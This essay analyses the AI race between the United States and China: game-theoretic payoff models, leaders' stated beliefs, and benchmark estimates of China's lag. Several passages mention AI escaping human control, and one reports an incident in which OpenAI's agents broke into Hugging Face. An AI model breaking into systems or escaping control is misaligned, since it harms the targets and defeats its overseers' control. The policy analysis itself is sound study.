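Preparations for sabotage can look much like preparations for war. To be able to disable a data centre at short notice, a state might plant malware in its power grid, recruit its staff and map nearby air defences, and it would do many of the same things before a war. Mueller warns that preventive action against a rival's military AI, if traceable, may encourage the impression that the attacker is preparing for war. The rival then has a preemptive motive for striking as well as a preventive one. This is the most direct way for the belief to lead to war, and it can happen even if neither state is close to AGI.

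Root finds a similar trap in a game between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the simplest version of the game the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, or the option of a preemptive strike, makes the situation even less stable.

These loops don't have to run out of control. If each state answers ten units of new effort by its rival with six of its own, the responses shrink, and an initial ten units lead to a total of 25 across both states. If each answers ten with eleven, the responses grow without limit. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth for AI. Mueller notes that hostility between states has always been common but wars between them have been rare, especially in the past 80 years, which gives some reason for hope.

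### How much trust restraint requires

A simple game shows how a belief about the prize can change what a state should do. Two states each choose whether to race for AGI or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one state's payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above two-thirds. The outcomes where both states hold back and where both race are stable, because in either case neither state gains by switching alone.

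If the leaders come to believe that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't solve it, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still race. The leaders' changed opinion of the prize is enough to produce this result, even if AGI itself hasn't changed.

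The winner-take-all belief also makes defeat look worse, which has a different effect:

| Racing alone | Being left behind | Chance of rival's restraint needed to justify holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 67% |
| 3.5 | 0 | 80% |
| 3 | −10 | 92% |
| 5 | 0 | no chance is high enough |

A state that only wants to avoid defeat can hold back if it is sure enough that its rival will too, however terrible defeat looks. That assurance won't stop a state that sees a large enough prize in winning. Reassurance is therefore more promising between frightened governments than between ambitious ones, although each government may have trouble telling which kind it faces.

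### Three models of the race

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer mutual restraint and each races only if it expects the other to. They think the winner-take-all premise makes racing less attractive, because a race for such a powerful technology could bring war, loss of control over the AI, or a dangerous concentration of power at home. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1. Racing alone is worth 2 and being left behind 0, on the reading that fits their text. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

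Those numbers are illustrative, and another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. So the United States goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build the technology.

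Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, allow for either kind of game and work out what decides between them. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers. Accelerating is better whatever the rival does when

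(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

A country's expected benefit from accelerating alone is the improvement in its odds of winning multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. When this benefit is smaller than c, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, and the countries have to coordinate on the better outcome.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so that the left side is 16. If c is 20, restraint can work, but the model's payoffs imply that a country should hold back only if its rival is at least 16 ÷ 20, or 80 percent, likely to do the same. If leaders then decide that winning is worth 200, the left side rises to 36 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries accelerate, each still has a 50 percent chance of winning, as it would if both had held back, but both lose c.

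Beliefs about timing also matter. In another version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI arrives at random in any of many rounds, and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Suppose the left side of the condition exceeds c by 16, and each country sticks to one path until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as it earns a country about 0.84 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, restraint has to earn 16 more per round. Leaders who think AGI is close will therefore find restraint harder to sustain, even if they expect no more from AGI than before.

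The model gives both countries the same beliefs, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. This matters because one believer may be enough to start a race. In the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a state that mistakenly puts the prize at 5 will race. Its rival may know that the prize is only 3, but it should race too, since it would get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. This holds even if the rival is only 40 percent sure that the other state believes the prize is 5.

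Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks when a state would deploy an AGI that might cause a global catastrophe, and reaches a bleaker result. Suppose the loser of the race gets nothing, and the AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe, costs 10 to deploy, and would do 200 worth of damage to each state if it went wrong. Deploying has a positive expected value only if a safe AGI would be worth more than 62.5. But deploying first is better than letting the rival do so if a safe AGI would be worth more than 12.5. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where a rational state deploys even though it expects a net loss.

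A worse catastrophe doesn't discourage the state. If the damage were 1,000 instead of 200, the upper limit would rise to 262.5 and the lower limit would stay at 12.5. The catastrophe would hit both states no matter which caused it, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second.

The same cancellation occurs in Abraham and colleagues' model. Once the rival has accelerated, a country incurs c whatever it does, so c no longer affects its choice. The models differ mainly in what they assume about the rival. Katzke and Futerman think a state can still be persuaded that its rival will hold back, while Tan describes a race already under way, in which each state assumes the other will deploy if it doesn't. If Tan is right, preventing a race would achieve more than trying to stop one by warning the participants about catastrophe.

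Tan's result also depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. In the example with damage of 200, guaranteeing the loser about 44 percent of the prize would eliminate the suicide region. His model shows how the belief could lead two governments into a gamble that neither would take alone, but it can't show that the belief leads to war, because it is about deploying AGI rather than attacking a rival.

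### Whether saying less would help

If a lead in AGI really would be decisive, keeping quiet about it would not remove the danger. A lagging state that had not been warned would lose time it could have used to hide its nuclear forces better or negotiate limits.

Mueller recommends that a state leading the race against an insecure rival avoid overselling AGI's military and coercive potential. This is good advice whether or not the advantage is real, because exaggeration frightens the rival without giving it accurate information. It may be hard to follow, though. Mueller notes that the US government has a relatively small voice in discussions of AGI compared with companies and individuals who promote it to attract investment. A rival could easily mistake their claims for American strategy.

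Kreps sees the greater danger in the ambiguous period before AGI, which she expects to last 15 to 30 years. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten the ambiguous period, provided governments could track each other's progress through published test results, computing capacity and energy use. AGI might later help keep the peace by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions.

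Kreps's proposal depends on openness, which the winner-take-all belief discourages. She accepts that a state that opens up while its rival hides may be at a disadvantage. A government that expects the loser to lose everything will be especially unwilling to risk that, and it would have little reason to trust a simulation built by its rival.

The Cold War comparison also partly weakens Kreps's argument. Brundage points out that the nuclear balance became somewhat stable only after the two sides had spent a long time developing ideas such as mutual assured destruction, investing in diplomacy and getting their militaries talking. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, so a faster race would leave less time to learn as well as less time for misjudgement. Brundage also expects a much shorter timetable than Kreps does, predicting that by the end of 2027 computers will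 do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. In that case, the long ambiguity that worries Kreps would hardly occur.

Ambiguity might even restrain states. Vaynman and Volpe expect a state with a temporary lead to be unsure how large the lead is and how long it will last, which gives the state less reason to try anything dramatic. That is some comfort to a lagging state that fears what the leader would do with its advantage, but less to one that assumes the worst about what it can't see.

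Clark describes the problem this creates for people who advise governments. They can inform policymakers thoroughly about how much powerful AI might change the world, or they can "mostly not discuss this with them" and hope that the machines bring stability. He writes that most people would immediately call it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but the RAND finding that believers are more likely to attack gives some reason to doubt that answer.

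The choice is less stark than that, because advisers also decide what to tell leaders. They can explain why a lead might not be decisive as well as why it might be. They can also stress the dangers of the technology. In Abraham and colleagues' model, doing so raises c and can make restraint stable again.

But warnings about danger can backfire if each government trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Tan shows that such a government has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to the damage from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference it sees between the two AGIs' probabilities of being safe. In the example with damage of 200, suppose it thinks its own AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent. The extra incentive is 20, twice the cost of deployment. The government would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it, to stop its rival from deploying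 one it considers more dangerous.

The effect of a warning also depends on who hears it. Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation needs common knowledge of the risks and a way for each country to check what the other is doing. If an adviser persuades only one government that a race would be catastrophic, that government still has to worry that its rival hasn't heard the warning or doesn't believe it. In all of these models, a state that expects its rival to race should race as well.

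## What leaders in Washington and Beijing appear to believe

These dangers all depend on whether the people who would order an attack believe that an AI lead is winner-take-all. Politicians in both countries often say that AI matters enormously, but that is a much weaker claim. A leader might expect the country ahead in AI to be richer and better armed without expecting it to rule everyone else, let alone permanently, and only a belief in lasting domination gives much reason for war.

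### Washington

In 2024 a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. The commission clearly thought it important to get AGI first, but it may not have expected to keep it from everyone else. The original Manhattan Project gave the United States a nuclear monopoly for only four years.

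President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 carries more weight than advice to Congress because it is government policy. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quotes his foreword, which calls for America to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The word "maintain" shows that he wants the lead to last, but it doesn't predict that it will, and it implies that America could lose the lead without continued work.

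The plan does not mention AGI. Dean Ball, who worked on it as a White House adviser, told TIME that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion was "overblown and unlikely to happen". His account is the best evidence that the administration did not hold the winner-take-all belief at that time, since that belief usually rests on an intelligence explosion. But Ball was describing opinion in 2025, before much of the progress that has since alarmed people in the industry.

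In September 2026 Trump proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan is too short to show whether he meant that winning is valuable or that the winner rules permanently. His fondness for "super intelligence" doesn't settle the question either, because he uses the term to mean artificial intelligence in general, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* points out.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has come closer to saying that the AI race is winner-take-all. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said on 8 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that he thought even America's defences would not matter. In these remarks he describes defeat as ruinous, but he doesn't explain how China would overcome the American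 nuclear deterrent or whether China's advantage would last.

In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, summarises Bessent as saying that a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient. That would be the winner-take-all belief in full, but Sheehan's summary goes well beyond Bessent's reported words in September.

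Bessent had been much calmer in May, when he called China a distant second that was "trailing substantially", as IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* reports. His two statements are compatible, since he could consider the lead comfortable and still think losing it would be a disaster. The language in Congress is just as strong but no more specific. In June Senator Jim Banks (2026), an Indiana Republican, called AI a "moral race" that America must not lose, and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described America as the superhero and China as the supervillain.

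Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds no office, but his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" made the size of the American lead central to the debate about slowing down. In a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei argues that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they lead authoritarian states, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. By this reasoning, if the lead were eight months, a delay of up to eight months would be safe, but a longer one would give China the lead. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible and use some of it for safety. His position assumes that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous, but not that it would be permanent.

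Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody gave her a clear answer. American policy seemed to her to imply that a larger lead is always better. She argues that fear of what China might do influences this judgement more than test results, which consistently show Chinese models behind. If she is right, American leaders could feel they were about to lose while they were still ahead. They would then have the motives of a lagging state and the greater capacity to attack that Burdette and Demelash see in a leading one.

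### Beijing

China's official plans concentrate on putting AI to use. The new Five-Year Plan calls for deepening "AI+", the policy of spreading AI through industry, science and government. Yang Jianlei quotes this call in his essay for *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), a collection published in June 2026 in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a Communist Party theory magazine. Yang calls AI a new kind of production tool. He rejects the idea that it is a digital life form or an all-powerful black box, and warns that such myths could lead to strategic misjudgement.

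Yang thinks China's advantages are its electricity supply, its complete range of industries and the millions of factories where companies can try out AI. He admits that China depends on others for the best training chips, but he expects competition to shift from model size towards practical use, which would suit China. If so, a country could gain a great deal from AI that someone else had invented first. He does worry that China's habit of following others leaves it struggling to catch up whenever one generation of technology replaces another, which is a reason to want to lead but not a fear of permanent subjugation.

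Sheehan similarly says that AI is now by far the technology China's leaders care about most, but mainly because it could improve so many industries. He thinks they judge the evidence without assuming where it leads, whereas Americans tend to ask whether each new result means AGI is near. Rendall and colleagues likewise write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

However, the Chinese state does pay attention to AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* notes that the Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. The same Chinese term could have meant "general-purpose AI" when Beijing used it in 2017, but that reading is now hard to defend. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) also found that China's leading state-funded institutes were exploring routes to AGI other than large language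 models. American analysts who looked only for a Chinese copy of OpenAI could have missed this work.

Security officials put more emphasis on rivalry. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as the main battleground of China's competition with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. He listed threats to Party rule, critical infrastructure and the military. His ministry runs foreign intelligence, so his opinion would matter in any decision about sabotage. But his description of AI doesn't show that he expects a lead in it to settle the competition permanently.

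### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an article about an "intelligence explosion". According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan considered this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slower development, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

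The article is relevant because the winner-take-all argument assumes an intelligence explosion. But the danger it describes is that AI escapes everyone's control, not that the first country to build it dominates the rest, so its claims are consistent with no country winning.

Earlier Chinese texts had the same emphasis. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Zhong Yan wrote a commentary for *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong retells Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips, but leaves out his argument that one project might take over the world. Zhong accepts loss of control as a real risk and insists that China should keep developing AI while it improves regulation. China's cyberspace regulator had warned in 2025 that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence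 and compete with humanity for control.

A government could have reason to stop a rival's AI project on these grounds alone. Zhong blames the Hugging Face incident on America's market-led approach and its neglect of safety. If Chinese leaders thought an American company was about to lose control of a superintelligence, they might consider sabotage even if they did not expect the United States to dominate them. But Zhong recommends laws, monitoring and emergency plans, and Chinese officials have been suspicious of foreign calls to slow down. In September a foreign ministry spokesman called such American proposals "fearmongering".

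### Chinese laboratories

The forum writer jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take AGI seriously but not artificial superintelligence. The claim about AGI has good support. Thompson cites a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms are keener on AGI and self-improving AI than most people think, though he called himself an outlier.

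The second half of that claim is less certain. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told his staff in July that the company would spend two years concentrating on AI that can improve itself. In September, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions published a five-stage plan for such systems, described in CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. In the first stage, an AI makes improvements that engineers have designed, and in the last it keeps refining its methods for improving itself. The researchers gave no timetable. But a company that pursues this goal is working on the mechanism that is supposed to produce superintelligence, even if its managers don't call it that.

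Qian's ChinaTalk essay on self-improvement may explain the apparent difference. She writes that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge through robots learning from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine software suddenly improving itself. She suspects that each side's forecast reflects its resources, since the United States has more chips and China has more factories. Progress that depends on physical machines would probably be slower, which would weaken the motive for a preventive attack.

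Chinese engineers also seem confident that they can follow American advances. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Yao Shunyu of Tencent says that once someone has proved a method works, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within months. He worries more that too few of them take risks on unproven ideas. That confidence might not survive an intelligence explosion, but a government that shares it will expect any American advantage to be temporary.

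### Chinese fears of American dominance

The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu imagines a permanent winner in a widely read blog post of September 2026, translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He asks what society would become if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI "forever", and compares the danger to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Several prominent outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically.

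Liu fears a company more than a country, and his remedy is to give everyone cheap, open AI. His post is still important evidence that a fear of permanent exclusion can spread in China without government prompting. American statements may be adding to that fear. Liu wrote at about the time Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would endanger the world, and each man described a win by the other's side as intolerable.

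Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, has said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Taken literally, this is the policy that Hendrycks and colleagues expect of a lagging state. But the measures Gao mentions are much milder than an attack. He wants China to promote open-source AI and use its control over rare earths, metals that high-technology industry needs. Gao is not a government official, and in his reported remarks he does not address whether an American lead would threaten China's nuclear forces. American sceptics base most of their case on this issue, which Chen, Yang and Zhong don't discuss either.

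Beijing's reaction to a real American advance is more informative than Gao's slogan. Mint reported that Chinese officials were alarmed when Anthropic released Mythos, a system that can find security flaws automatically, and pressed domestic companies to match it. But Mythos was one model with a limited lead, so their reaction is weak evidence of what they would do if they thought they could no longer catch up.

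### The *Infinite Potential* exercises

RAND's *Infinite Potential* offers some evidence of how the belief affects advice. Predd and colleagues describe six runs of an exercise in which participants advised a US president, in a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser. Participants first received intelligence that China's leaders had approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had asked for government help after passing what it claimed was the threshold for AGI.

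The participants disagreed about whether the first to reach AGI would keep its advantage, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly. The calls for a more aggressive response, mentioned earlier, came from those who thought AGI did favour the first mover. Participants' views on this also affected how seriously they considered measures that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

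This supports the claim that the winner-take-all belief makes people more willing to take risks, but the exercise can't show that the belief was the cause, because RAND did not assign beliefs at random. People who already favoured a hard line on China may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage.

The exercise is especially weak evidence about Beijing. The participants played Americans in a scenario where an American company might already have reached AGI, so they were not in the position of a lagging state. Chinese leaders would have different intelligence reports, a different political system and, if Sheehan is right, a different idea of what AI is for. They would also face an opponent with more computing power. Any participant who imagined what China would do probably started from American assumptions about AGI.

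Games that include both sides have a related problem. A TIME reporter watched one called Intelligence Rising, in which a dozen former officials, academics and AI researchers formed rival teams and raced each other. The game ended with an AI wiping out humanity. Its designers expect powerful and dangerous AI within a few years and built that expectation into the rules, so players who act as if AGI will be overwhelming may only be responding sensibly to the game.

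### Why public statements may mislead

Public statements often have a purpose besides expressing the speaker's beliefs. Bessent's September remarks seemed aimed at Americans who objected to data centres near their homes. Amodei argued for tighter controls on chips while his company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Z.ai announced its plans for a "fully self-training system" while explaining how it would spend part of a $5 billion fundraising round. The speakers may have been sincere, but each had a reason to make AI sound momentous whatever they privately thought.

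Chinese officials have the opposite incentive when they speak to foreigners. Admitting that an American lead frightened them would tell Washington that its chip restrictions were working. Soon after *Qiushi*'s warning, the Global Times article *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* ridiculed the suggestion that China might panic about AI and called Chinese discussion of it clear-eyed. A calm tone in state media is therefore weak evidence that the leadership is calm.

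Governments keep their most useful assessments secret. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began holding meetings in the White House Situation Room to prepare for AGI. Officials from the military, the intelligence agencies and several departments tried to anticipate how the United States and China would respond to each other in a race. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended. Chinese leaders may have held similar meetings and reached conclusions very different from anything published in *Qiushi*.

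Even an accurate account of what leaders believe could soon be out of date. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic said that he and the company's AI, Claude, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Nobody had yet verified it. Within days Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced that "superintelligence is arriving", and a member of Congress called for a ban on it. Both were reacting to an advance by their own country's industry. Chinese officials watching the same event would have had to consider that an American company controlled the AI.

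Suppose a government's leaders think there is a 20 percent chance that a rival will dominate them permanently. They then see a breakthrough that they consider five times as likely to happen if domination is coming as it would be otherwise. Their estimate should rise to about 56 percent, which is above the 47 percent at which a non-nuclear war became worthwhile in the earlier illustration.

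## Whether a lagging state can expect to catch up

A foreign breakthrough is much less alarming to a government that expects to copy it within months. States that let another go first and then quickly copy it or catch up are called fast followers. In the earlier illustration, leaders who were certain of being dominated would not start even a non-nuclear war unless they expected the domination to last more than 12 years. If they expected to catch up in one or two years, they would do better to wait, although sabotage might still tempt them if it would do them little harm. If their state never falls far behind, the leading state may not gain a decisive advantage.

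### How far behind China is

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American, so the gap between the two types of model is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. The match is inexact because some Chinese companies also keep their strongest models closed.

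Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. It found that every frontier model on that index since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026, it found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January.

Cyber capability matters more to a government worried about attack. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that these models lag the frontier by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months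 before it. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025. It may not have narrowed since. An October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a different set of cyber tests.

Estimates of the gap depend heavily on who chooses the tests. According to DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind American models in spring 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it about eight months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44 and 78 percent. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and many of those tests are now so easy that all the top models score close to full marks.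 CAISI also committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more believable. The forum post *How far behind are open models* likewise finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-owned China Daily, reported that the best Chinese models were within about 3 percent of their American rivals, the smallest gap on record. A small difference in scores can still mean a lag of many months, as the GPQA result shows. But if Chinese leaders believe the 3 percent figure, they have less reason to attack than if they believed CAISI's less flattering assessment.

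Opinion also shifts with each release. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on one widely used index. American policymakers had been reassured by estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might be gone. By mid-September Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). British and American government testers also found it far behind the leading US models on cyber tasks, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. A government that judged the race by the latest headline could have swung between panic and complacency within two months.

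All these tests cover models that outsiders can use, and a laboratory may have a better one in private. Suppose an American company uses its best model internally for three months before releasing it, while a Chinese company waits only one month. If the tests showed a gap of four months, the real gap would be six. If both companies waited equally long, the measured gap would be correct.

Using any of these numbers as a forecast raises a further problem. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The published figures measure the first, but a government deciding whether to wait needs the second. The two can differ a lot. Epoch AI compares the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 to the gap between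 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. If followers progressed at that pace, they would need about eight months to close a gap that Epoch measures as a four-month lag.

### How capability spreads

How quickly a follower can catch up depends on what it can copy and what it must build itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, roughly the position of many Chinese companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

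Once a laboratory shows that something is possible, others put more effort into reproducing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies followed OpenAI's first "reasoning" model within months, some using much less computing power for training. But even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leader kept improving.

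Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, which at present probably helps the leading state more than the lagging one. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay.

A state that can't train a frontier model can download an open-weight one. This matters most to a country like Russia, which could stay only months behind for as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their best models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each.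 A state with a six-month-old model would therefore still have a way to threaten a leader.

A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, were enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computing a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, accused Chinese developers of distilling models aggressively and maliciously, The Korea Times reports. The leading companies could largely prevent distillation by keeping their best models to themselves.

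A state that steals a model's parameters gets the finished model without having to train it. Delaney suggests that a lagging state might never fall far behind if companies still hadn't secured their models well into an intelligence explosion. The lagging state would need enough chips to run its copies, though, and it would have to keep stealing because the leader would soon replace each stolen model with a newer one.

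Together, these routes give a lagging state good reason to expect to follow the leader, but much less reason to expect to overtake it. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the computing power probably can't make up the whole difference. It thinks Chinese companies have stayed a fairly steady distance behind because the gap in computing power hasn't changed much.

### Getting a model and using it

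A few months' delay might not matter if countries take years to put AI to work. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that American security officials are wrong to picture a sprint to AGI and should prepare for a "diffusion marathon", in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, across many industries. In his view, this matters more than dominating the industry where the technology began, and it takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. If AI follows the same pattern, a lagging state can lose the race to invent AGI and still become the stronger country.

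An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that China is probably ahead in this slower contest. It points out that China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. But Ding has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. The risk of preventive attack, though, depends on whether Chinese leaders think their country is good at adoption, and their official plans suggest that they do.

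Slow adoption also limits what the leader can do with its advantage. According to The Cipher Brief, the US military can take more than a year to certify an AI supplier and its model. If China is seven months behind, it could have an equally good model before American forces start using the American one.

This argument from the history of electricity is weakest for a state that expects the decisive advantage to come from an intelligence explosion, which is where the winner-take-all belief is strongest. A laboratory can put a new model to work on AI research the day it finishes training, and an intelligence agency could use one to find weaknesses in a rival's networks soon afterwards. Neither has to wait for factories or hospitals to adopt the model.

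### When a constant lag becomes a large gap

As the earlier example of a six-month lead showed, the same delay matters more when progress is faster. If AI capability doubles every four months, a follower four months behind has half the leader's capability. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same four months contain four doublings, and the leader is 2⁴ = 16 times as capable. In general, the ratio between them is

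2^(L/D)

where L is the follower's lag and D is the doubling time, both in months. The table applies this to the four-month and seven-month lags measured above and to a nine-month lag.

| Capability doubles every | 4 months behind | 7 months behind | 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times | 23 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times | 512 times |

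The gap would take time to open. If the leader switched overnight from a four-month to a one-month doubling time, it would be about 3 times as capable as its rival after one month, 6 times after two and 16 times after four. The rival would then accelerate too, and the ratio would hold steady until the leader slowed down. If the acceleration lasted four months, the leader would have a 16-fold advantage only briefly, and the follower would catch up over the next four months. If the acceleration lasted two years, the leader would have that advantage for 20 months.

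To keep the ratio at 2 when capability doubles monthly, the follower would have to cut its lag to one month. That would be very hard if training alone takes three months, and a three-month lag would leave the leader 8 times as capable. Faster research might shorten training as well, but the lag could just as easily grow. Epoch AI expects leading companies to increasingly use their best AI to speed up their own research, and thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of computing power stayed the same. Leaders would also have more reason to keep such systems private, which would end distillation when followers needed it most.

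A 16-fold lead in capability is not necessarily a 16-fold lead in power. If capability means the length of task an AI can complete, the leader's system might finish a 16-hour job while its rival's could manage only an hour's work. That could help the leader greatly in finding software flaws but only slightly in building submarines. Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to escape mutual deterrence, so even a 20-month lead might be too short. The leader would have to use that time to stop its rival from catching up.

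Followers have kept up at the recent pace of progress, but nobody has observed whether they can at four times that pace, so their record of short lags is poor evidence about the period that matters most. AISI similarly says that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber capability that two American models made in April 2026.

### Export controls and secrecy

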